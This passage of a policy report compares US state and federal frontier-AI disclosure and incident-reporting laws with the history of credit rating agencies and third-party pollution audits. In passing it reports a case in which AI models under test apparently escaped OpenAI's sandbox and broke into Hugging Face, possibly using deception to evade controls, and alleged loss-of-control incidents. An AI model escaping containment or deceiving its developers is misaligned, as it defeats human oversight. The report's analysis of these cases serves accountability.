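Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives SB 53's start date as 1 January 2026. The statute does not specify a date, but this is the usual one for a California statute passed the year before.

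Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the Illinois Act's effective date. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) adds that some duties, including the audit, start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) places both the framework and the audit in 2028, and the statute confirms this. The statute sets no separate date for model reports, incident reports or summaries of internal risk, so these duties presumably begin when the Act takes effect in 2027.

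In 2027, this timetable requires a large developer to summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, although Illinois does not yet require it to have a framework. This should matter little in practice, because California already requires one from the same companies.

### Who has to comply

The state laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations to determine whether a company is a frontier developer. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer has more obligations if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, which makes it a "large frontier developer".

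A company that used 3 × 10^26 operations to train its model and earned $4 billion last year would pass both thresholds. It would have to publish a framework, include its risk assessments in each model report, send the state government summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and report incidents.

A hypothetical start-up uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original training run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so it is a frontier developer only because the reinforcement learning counts toward the total. It earned $90 million last year, far below the revenue threshold for large developers. It must publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report incidents, and it may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But it doesn't have to publish a framework or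 anything about its safety tests, and the main fines in all three laws apply only to large developers.

Suppose a small laboratory had $200 million in revenue last year. It trains its model partly on the outputs of a stronger one and needs only 4 × 10^25 operations, but the model is as good at hacking as the established company's. None of the three state laws would require the laboratory to disclose anything. Higher revenue would not change this, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have already passed the computing threshold.

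The EU's AI Act would treat these companies more alike. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, so all three would face the strictest duties if they offered their models in the EU. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

The FRONTIER Act would keep the threshold of 10^26 operations but replace the revenue test. A developer would count as large if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The start-up would qualify if it had spent $1.5 billion of its investors' money, and would then have to publish a framework and its risk assessments. This seems a better test for young companies, which can build very capable models long before they have many customers. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue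 and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would form a further tier, subject to continuing review by a licensed outside body. The small laboratory would remain exempt.

Computing power is easy to define, but it is only a rough guide to danger. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The federal bill would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them, which is hard to justify if better training methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power.

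Outsiders may also struggle to tell who is covered, because none of the state laws requires a developer to publish how much computing power it used. A company that publishes no framework could be breaking the law or could be below the threshold. New York and Illinois reduce this problem by requiring large developers to file a statement and by publishing a list of those that have filed.

### Frameworks, model reports and incident reports

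A framework describes how a developer will handle its models in general, a model report covers one release, and an incident report covers something that has gone wrong. A system card can serve as a model report because the state laws allow developers to include the required information in a longer document.

All three state laws list the same ten topics for a developer's framework to cover. These include the thresholds the developer uses to recognise dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

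Developers choose the content of their frameworks, but the law requires them to follow what they write. This gives them a reason to write vaguely, since a company is less likely to break a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" than a promise to delay a release. New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" may limit vagueness, depending on how strictly officials read it. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment.

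The state laws require developers to publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, and does not include giving it to outsiders mainly for evaluation. A company can therefore use a powerful model internally for months without publishing a report. During that time, large developers must send the state government summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments they make of internal use, but the public cannot obtain these summaries through freedom of information requests. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was still in testing, so it would not yet have needed a public report.

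The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting one. Under the state laws, unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no known injuries. A regulator could argue that the models used deception to escape OpenAI's controls, but otherwise the incident appears to fall outside California's definition. Even if all 80 incidents that the state's attorney general alleges in his lawsuit against OpenAI involved a loss of control, SB 53 may have required the company to report few of them.

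The FRONTIER Act drops the condition about death or injury for both stolen weights and loss of control. But it does not define "loss of control", so a developer could dispute whether the term covers a model that escaped from a test for a few hours. The EU code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harms such as serious damage to property. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that fits the Hugging Face case better than anything in the state laws.

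Incident reports under the state laws are also exempt from freedom of information requests. The agencies will publish only anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because only a few companies build frontier models, officials may have to keep these annual summaries very general to avoid identifying any of them.

### What the laws require about evaluations

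For each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took under its framework. The state laws do not require it to explain its methods, so it can leave out the harness, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the human baseline.

A developer could arguably meet much of the requirement for published test results with a short statement, as long as it was true and not misleading: "We tested the model for biological and cyber risks. It remained below our thresholds, and two outside organisations took part." Most of the detail in Anthropic's card for Opus 5 was therefore probably voluntary, and the laws would do little to stop the company from publishing a much shorter card next time.

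Illinois requires the summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would help researchers who use software to collect results from many companies, but it does not add any facts that the summaries leave out. In New York, the State Senate's text of the RAISE Act lets the office that administers the act consider additional publication requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. That office could probably require a standard evaluation form without a new statute.

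The FRONTIER Act is less clear about how much detail it would require. It would require information about each assessment and its results, which could mean a full account, but the next paragraph of the Act calls these items "summaries". The Commerce Department could prescribe formats for the reports, so the amount of detail would depend largely on the department's regulations.

The EU code requires much more detail in its Model Report, which developers send to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must describe the tasks, the scoring, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, and any available comparison with human baselines. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. An official could use these samples to check whether the model failed a task or the scoring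 program rejected a correct answer.

Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the AI Act still requires companies that don't sign to keep a detailed description of their evaluation strategies and results, and to give it to the AI Office on request. The code asks for a public summary of the Model Report only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The European public may therefore know no more than the American public about how a developer tested its model, even though European officials can learn a great deal.

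### One national standard or many state laws

Supporters of a national standard argue that a company cannot sensibly follow a different set of rules in every state. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who introduced the FRONTIER Act, promised "clear rules of the road" for developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, raised the concern that states could define AI products differently. He also worried that smaller businesses might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

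The tech trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

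These figures cover every kind of AI law, so they are weak evidence about the cost of disclosure rules for frontier models. California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds and nearly the same lists of required information. Davis Wright Tremaine concluded that they have created a de facto national standard. A developer could write one framework and one detailed report for each model, then report all incidents within 72 hours. The patchwork argument would be stronger if more states passed laws with different definitions. The laws also exempt most small businesses, so Schruers's concern about those businesses applies better to other AI rules.

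Those who favour state laws point out that Congress has not passed a federal one. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker blamed special interests for the delay when he signed SB 315 on 6 July (Springfield Business Journal, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, told the December panel that states are "laboratories of democracy". The record so far partly supports him, since New York set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's and Illinois added an audit.

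Fiefia's position is closer to the industry's than it first appears. He thinks the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of matters such as fraud and children's safety. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, would also accept a national law that matches the strongest state protections. For frontier models, the main disagreement is therefore over whether a federal law should set a minimum or a maximum for state protections.

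The July text of the FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The ban explicitly covers disclosure of the methods and benchmarks that developers use to test for catastrophic risks. The bill would therefore stop New York from requiring developers to publish their methods, but it would not clearly require publication itself. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, and regulate how businesses and individuals use AI.

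### Attempts to override state rules

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission argued, in a policy statement it opened for comment, that federal law already overrides some state AI laws where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

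Political pressure has stopped at least one state disclosure bill. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but failed in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia has since won a seat in the Senate and plans to reintroduce the bill.

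The federal bill has already changed several times. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a broader draft, released in June by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would have overridden state laws for three years. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the override. According to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Trahan as a cosponsor, draws on that draft. At the December panel, Fiefia still criticised a three-year override in the bill, but the July text has no time limit, so its override could last longer.

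On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the override into a minimum standard, so that more protective state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the full text had not appeared. A minimum standard would raise disputes over which law is more protective. For example, a state might require incident reports within 24 hours but define incidents more narrowly than the federal law does.

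Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) judged in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters wanted action on AI but that its form remained unclear. H.R. 9925 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The New York and Illinois laws will have taken effect by that date.

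## How credit rating agencies were regulated and what changed

Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would license outside bodies to review the largest developers. Financial regulators have relied on private assessors for much longer. Credit rating agencies, such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. They assign grades from AAA for the safest debts to D for debts already in default. Grades of BBB− and above are investment grade, and lower ones are speculative, or "junk".

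The company that issues a bond usually chooses and pays the agency that rates it, an arrangement called issuer-pays. Investors see the rating for free and want it to be accurate, but the issuer prefers a high rating because it lowers the interest the issuer has to offer.

### How issuers came to pay

Agencies at first sold their ratings to investors, a business that depended on subscribers not sharing them. Issuers were easier to charge, and *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites the economist Lawrence White's observation that the switch to an issuer-pays model in the early 1970s coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying. In early 2008, S&P charged up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed for most corporate bonds, with a minimum of $67,500, so rating a $500 million bond could cost its issuer $212,500.

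Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in July 1974, so for about four years only one of the two agencies was paid by issuers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' grades for the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's grades were lower than Moody's before S&P began charging issuers, then rose until the two no longer differed. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, which lowered interest costs by roughly 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. A general change in the bond market cannot explain the rise, because Moody's grades served as the benchmark.

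Higher grades can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same switches and found that the agencies' ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of agencies that investors paid. This could mean that S&P had been too pessimistic before 1974. But Jiang and colleagues found that S&P raised its grades only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. Better information alone would explain that pattern only if S&P happened to learn most about those same bonds.

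Charging investors does not remove the conflict of interest either. An investor who already owns a bond loses money when an agency downgrades it. Research summarized in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that clients' preferences are likely to bias investor-paid ratings, though less so when the rated company has more sophisticated investors.

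### How regulation made certain ratings necessary

US bank regulators restricted banks' purchases of speculative bonds as early as 1936, and they used the agencies' ratings to decide which bonds were speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds, but only if the rating came from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". For three decades SEC staff granted this status by letter, giving most weight to whether the main users of ratings already considered the agency credible. A new agency therefore needed a national reputation to win recognition, but many clients would not hire an agency without it.

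Other laws added to the demand. A 1984 statute let many banks and insurers treat privately issued mortgage securities like government bonds if a recognized agency had given the securities one of its two highest grades. Many pension funds and money market funds could buy only investment-grade bonds.

These rules changed what buyers wanted from a rating. An insurer benefits from a bond's AAA rating even if it privately doubts the rating, because its regulator lets it hold less capital against AAA bonds. The seller also wants the high rating, so both have little reason to complain that the agency was too generous.

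### Mortgage securities before 2008

The conflict did the most damage in structured products, which banks build from pools of loans. A bank collects thousands of mortgages and sells claims on the repayments in layers called tranches. The top tranche is paid first, so it can earn an AAA grade even if many of the loans are poor. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) repeats the process with a pool that often consists of tranches from earlier deals. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported that Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007.

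To decide how much of a deal could be rated AAA, the agency used a computer model to simulate how many loans would fail together and calculate how large the top tranche could be. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, describe how the bank selling the deal could influence that decision. Banks had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. The bank and the agency then negotiated over the assumptions. If they could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and perhaps use another agency.

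Griffin and Tang obtained one large agency's records for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They compared the share of each deal that qualified for AAA under the agency's model with the share that received the grade. The actual share was larger in 84% of cases, by 12.1 percentage points on average. The agency made the biggest adjustments to the deals with the lowest model results. In the bottom fifth, 42.6% of the deal qualified for AAA under the model, but the agency gave the grade to 69.4%. For a $1 billion CDO, that meant $268 million of additional AAA debt. In the top fifth, the agency made almost no adjustment.

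Factors that could justify overruling the agency's model, such as an experienced manager or insurance against losses, did not explain the adjustments, and the CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more downgrades. Griffin and Tang also found that only 1.4% of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met the agency's published limit on the risk of default for that grade. They estimated that the tranches would have received BBB on average if the agency had followed both its model and its limit.

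More than 11,000 of the downgrades that began in 2007 affected securities rated AAA, according to *The Credit Rating Crisis*. Its published version, *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010), attributes 42% of financial institutions' write-downs worldwide to collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) built from asset-backed securities. Citigroup alone had written off $34.1 billion on these CDOs by October 2008.

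The agencies' defenders point out that the grades still carried information. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) found that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with higher grades defaulted less often over ten years, which means the agencies ranked them roughly correctly. But a bank's capital requirement depends on the grade itself, so a correct ranking is little help if AAA debt is several grades riskier than its label.

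### The arithmetic of ratings shopping

Ratings shopping means asking several assessors for an opinion and using only the most favourable. Suppose each assessor wrongly passes a bad product 10% of the time. A seller who asks *n* assessors and can hide the failures obtains at least one pass with probability

1 − 0.9^n

The risk that a bad product reaches the market with a pass roughly triples to 27% with three assessors and quadruples to 41% with five, even though each assessor is as careful as before.

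The calculation assumes that the assessors make independent errors at the same rate and that none lowers its standards to win the work. It also assumes that the seller needs only one pass to sell the product and does not improve it between attempts.

If the seller must disclose every opinion it sought, the chance of at least one wrong pass from three assessors is still 27%, but buyers can see the failures and decide how many passes to require.

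| Assessors asked | At least one wrong pass | A majority pass wrongly | All pass wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |

Extra opinions help a dishonest seller if it can hide the failures; otherwise they help the buyer. Suppose half of all products are bad, and that each assessor independently passes 90% of good products and 10% of bad ones. If the seller asks only one assessor, a product that passes has a 90% chance of being good. If sellers can ask three and show only a pass, the chance falls to 79%. If the buyer can see that a product passed once and failed twice, the chance is only 10%.

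Disclosure works less well when assessors make the same mistakes. If they all use the same faulty test, which passes 10% of bad products, then a bad product that passes with one assessor passes with all of them. The seller gains nothing by shopping around for an assessor, but three published passes are no more reassuring than one. Disclosure also fails if the seller can get an informal hint of the result before making a formal request, as banks could by running the rating agencies' software. A useful rule would therefore cover preliminary opinions.

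Evidence from the mortgage market suggests that shopping was only part of the problem. *The Credit Rating Crisis* found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, which is what shopping would produce. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by one agency. The two agencies often disagreed about the quality of the loans and how many would default together, yet their AAA tranches were typically the same size. This suggests that an agency loosened its standards when its competitor would allow a larger AAA tranche, a practice called catering. Disclosing every opinion would not have exposed this, because the published opinions agreed.

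Ratings shopping was also much harder for ordinary corporate bonds. Becker and Milbourn explain that Moody's and S&P rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. The agencies can do this because companies publish detailed accounts, whereas issuers of structured products could avoid an unwanted rating by withholding information about the loans. Public disclosure thus reduced shopping by letting agencies rate bonds without the issuer's permission.

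### Competition and the entry of Fitch

Politicians who worried about the dominance of Moody's and S&P often called for more competition. Becker and Milbourn tested this idea by studying the growth of Fitch, a small agency until mergers and new management made it a serious competitor. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare how Moody's and S&P behaved in industries with more or less competition.

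The two older agencies gave higher grades where Fitch's share was larger, and those grades corresponded less closely to the interest rates investors demanded. S&P's grades also predicted default less accurately. In one of the study's calculations, speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

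Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had grown fastest in industries where defaults were hard to predict, which would produce the same pattern without any change in the agencies' behaviour. They predicted default from companies' accounts instead of their ratings, and these predictions were no worse in industries where Fitch had a large share. They concluded that competition probably reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, giving it less reason to protect that reputation.

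The study covers only corporate bonds, and it cites an exception from other research, which found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P began to compete with A.M. Best. Adding a second assessor may therefore help even if adding a third does not. In structured products after the crisis, though, *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* found that new agencies gave higher ratings than established ones, with suggestive evidence that the established agencies became more generous as the new ones grew.

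### Registration, disclosure and conflict rules

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced the SEC's letters with a formal registration process. The act gave the SEC power over agencies' records and conflicts of interest, but prohibited it from regulating the content of ratings or the methods behind them. The SEC registered the first agencies in 2007, too late to affect most of the mortgage ratings that failed.

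The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, the main American response to the crisis, required agencies to report on their internal controls, publish their methods and disclose how accurate their past ratings had been. It also required the SEC to examine every registered agency each year. Carrier Management (2013) reported that in the third round of examinations, one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methods, and all the large agencies lacked adequate records of some rating decisions. These examinations can establish whether an agency followed its procedures, but not whether the procedures were any good. SEC staff (2025) warn that registration is not a "seal of approval".

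SEC Rule 17g-7 requires an agency to publish a form with each rating that explains the method, the main assumptions and the limits of the data. The agency must also publish its rating history, so that outsiders can compare past ratings with later defaults. Rule 17g-5, which deals with conflicts of interest, requires a bank that arranges a structured product to give other registered agencies the same information it gives the agency it hired. This was meant to make unsolicited ratings possible, as they already were for corporate bonds. However, an agency that uses the information still has to find someone to pay for the work.

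Rule 17g-5 also bars an agency from issuing a rating requested by a client that provided 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year. Egan-Jones (2026), a small agency that mainly charges investors, asked for a temporary exemption after one client requested an unexpected number of ratings, and the SEC refused in March 2026. Egan-Jones argued that the rule protects its larger competitors, which have more clients. The same limit would be very hard to apply to frontier AI because an assessor would need at least 11 paying clients to keep each one below 10% of its revenue, and only a few companies build frontier models.

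Dodd-Frank also ordered federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their regulations, so that what a bank could hold would no longer depend on a rating. The agencies took until at least 2013 to finish much of this work. Insurers and investors still rely on ratings, because repealing a legal requirement does not end dependence on an assessor once it is built into contracts and habits. SEC staff note that insurers commonly use ratings from registered agencies to calculate how much capital they need, and Open Banker describes private investment mandates that still require a rating from S&P or Moody's by name.

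### Liability and the missing ratings

Agencies had long defended themselves in court by arguing that ratings are opinions protected by the First Amendment. Dodd-Frank made it easier for investors to sue an agency that had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate a security properly. It also repealed Rule 436(g), which had let issuers include ratings in their official sales documents without exposing the agency to liability as an expert.

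The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers print their ratings in those documents. SEC rules required the sales documents of many asset-backed securities to include ratings, so the market for new ones froze. The SEC then suspended the change for structured products but left it in place for corporate bonds, which issuers could sell without printing a rating. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, describe this episode as a case of strict penalties leading to a loss of information. The market froze because the law required a published rating but could not make the agencies provide one on the new terms.

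### Assigning agencies by a public board

In May 2010 the Senate voted for a more radical change. Senator Al Franken's amendment would have created a board, with investors in the majority, to choose which agency gave a structured product its first rating. The issuer would still have paid for the rating, but it could no longer have rewarded an agency for generous ratings by giving it more business. The board could have given more work to agencies with better records.

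Congress weakened the proposal in the final law, which required the SEC to study it before deciding on a system. The SEC published its *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* in December 2012 and held a public discussion the next year, but it never set up the board.

Assignment would have directly addressed ratings shopping, because an issuer cannot drop an agency it did not choose. It would also have made catering to issuers less profitable for the same reason. However, the board would have needed a way to tell good agencies from bad ones, which is difficult because bonds can take many years to default. Investors might also have treated an agency chosen by a public board as officially approved, which would have increased the reliance on ratings that Dodd-Frank was trying to reduce. An agency with guaranteed work might have had less reason to improve.

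### The European regime

The EU adopted its own regulation in 2009, and since 2011 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has supervised rating agencies directly. ESMA can fine an agency or withdraw its registration, but, like the SEC, it may not interfere with the content of ratings.

EU law goes further than American law in restricting ratings shopping. An agency must disclose which structured products issuers submitted to it for an initial review or preliminary rating, even if the issuer then hired another agency. Since 2013, the issuer of a structured product has also had to hire at least two agencies to rate it.

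In the earlier example, two assessors that the seller cannot choose would both pass a bad product only 1% of the time. But a seller who can consult five assessors and present the best two opinions has an 8% chance of getting at least two to pass a bad product. A requirement for two opinions therefore loses most of its value unless buyers also learn about the opinions the seller discarded.

### What happened to ratings after the reforms

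Supporters of Dodd-Frank expected agencies facing lawsuits and fines to rate more accurately. The legal risk could also make ratings less accurate, because an agency is likely to face legal trouble if a highly rated borrower defaults, but hardly anyone sues when a low-rated borrower doesn't. The safest response for the agency is to lower its grades, even if its analysts have found nothing wrong.

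Dimitrov and colleagues compared corporate bond ratings from 2006 to mid-2010 with those from the following two years. After the law passed, the odds that a bond received a speculative grade were 1.19 times as high as before, with differences between companies held constant. The odds of a false warning, which they define as a speculative grade for a bond that does not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. This measure is crude because most correctly graded speculative bonds do not default within a year either.

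Market prices provide better evidence. Before the law, a downgrade reduced a bond's price by 1.02% on average, and afterwards by 0.65%. The fall in the company's share price shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%. Bond investors' response to upgrades did not change. This suggests that investors had come to see some downgrades as agencies protecting themselves. The results held after the researchers accounted for the recession, but a before-and-after comparison around one law cannot rule out every other cause.

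The effects were strongest in industries where Fitch's market share was small, which is also where Becker and Milbourn had found the most accurate ratings. A valuable reputation gives an agency more reason to be accurate, but also to rate defensively when it is punished for only one kind of error.

European evidence is similar. Jones, Alsakka and colleagues found less inflation in ratings of financial institutions after the EU reforms, but also more unwarranted downgrades and false warnings. By contrast, *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) found that S&P's ratings of American state governments became higher and more stable. Dodd-Frank may therefore have affected some kinds of borrower more than others. None of these studies shows what would have happened to mortgage securities, the products that prompted the reforms, because that market had largely collapsed.

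Defensive grades also harm the companies that receive them. In *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, Arthur and Rabarison (2021) found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less after the law than similar companies without ratings.

### The market since the reforms

Ten agencies were registered with the SEC at the end of 2024, but the market remains concentrated. The three largest agencies' share of ratings fell only from 98% in 2007 to 97% in 2011. In more recent SEC figures, which Egan-Jones cited in March 2026, S&P had 50% and Moody's had 31.7% of about 2.11 million ratings.

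Smaller agencies have done better in particular markets. Kroll, founded after the crisis to compete with the big three, rated more new mortgage securities in 2025 than any other agency, according to *Kroll Stays Ahead in MBS, Fitch Gains Ground in ABS* (Bancroft, 2026). Small and medium-sized agencies also issue more than 80% of the private ratings on insurers' investments, which the public never sees, according to the SEC staff report. A study by America's insurance regulators found that private ratings from smaller agencies were notably higher on average than the regulators' own, though Kroll criticised it as statistically unsound. If the finding is right, the old problem of inflated ratings has returned in a part of the market where outsiders cannot check them.

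The SEC still decides which rating agencies to register. In August 2026 it refused to register Egan-Jones to rate government bonds and asset-backed securities because the firm's application contained inaccurate information, as Corso (2026) reported in *SEC Rejects Egan-Jones' Bid To Rate Gov't Securities, ABS*. Egan-Jones kept its registrations to rate companies, insurers and financial institutions.

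### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI developer that chooses and pays its assessor has the same reason to prefer a lenient one as a bank choosing a rating agency for a mortgage security it wants to sell. Frontier AI resembles structured products more than corporate bonds because the developer controls most of the information. The developer can therefore shop for a lenient assessor unless it has to disclose every assessor it approached.

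A law that requires an audit creates demand for it even if no one finds it informative. The Illinois law could have this effect if companies need only show that they obtained a report. The danger would grow if insurers or government buyers began to require a passing grade, as financial regulators did with credit ratings.

Griffin and Tang's study also shows why the standard evaluation form should record both the test result and the decision that followed. They could measure the agency's departures from its model only because the records contained both the model's result and the final grade. Similar records from an AI developer would let a later investigator check whether exceptions always favoured the company.

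The comparison is weakest on checking whether the assessor was right. Suppose an agency gives 1,000 companies a grade that implies a 2% chance of default each year. About 20 should default in the first year. If 60 do, anyone can see that something is wrong. But Becker and Milbourn describe even this feedback as slow and imprecise, because agencies rate many bonds ten or twenty years before they mature.

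Suppose an AI assessor judges that each frontier model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. If ten such models operate for ten years without a catastrophe, that record is consistent with the estimate, but it is also consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a risk of almost 3% per model per year, about thirty times as high. The record therefore can't distinguish a careful assessor from a careless one. A catastrophe would provide the missing evidence, but the assessment was supposed to prevent one.

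Investors can check credit ratings against bond prices every day, and researchers used those prices to show that ratings had become less informative. No market price measures how dangerous an AI model is. Investors also have a reason to investigate bad ratings because they lose money by relying on them, whereas the victims of an AI catastrophe may never have bought the product or read the assessment.

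AI assessors can still build a record on narrower claims that can be checked against events. An assessor might state that a safeguard will withstand attack for six months, or that a model cannot escape from a particular test environment. The Hugging Face break-in would have counted against anyone who had approved OpenAI's sandbox. Regulators could require assessors to publish how often such claims were wrong, much as Rule 17g-7 requires rating histories. A good record would be evidence of competence at this kind of work, but it would provide little information about risks that nobody had tested.

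## What audits, trial registers and safety grades show in other sectors

Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and nobody could test how the agencies would have behaved otherwise. Economists came close to such a test in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where the environmental regulator let them change how randomly selected factories got their pollution auditors.

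### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. The factory chose and paid the auditor. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could strike off any auditor who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind. So many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

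Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 factories over two years. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within two weeks.
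4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The engineers also repeated some readings at factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for soot and dust from boilers, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

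The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories that had not chosen them. The improvement therefore came from the change in incentives rather than from more honest auditors.

Actual pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limits. It rarely took severe action against factories just over a limit, but when readings exceeded ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity more than 70% of the time. More truthful audits therefore gave only the worst polluters a strong reason to pollute less.

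The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much random assignment, central payment or rechecking each contributed. The evidence on the accuracy bonus is weaker because every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, but something else could have caused the jump. The researchers doubt that higher pay alone would have helped, since an unsupervised auditor could simply have kept the money.

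The reform also did not make more factories submit audits. Roughly 30% in each group sent none in a typical year. The study covered only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and the engineers who checked them might eventually collude.

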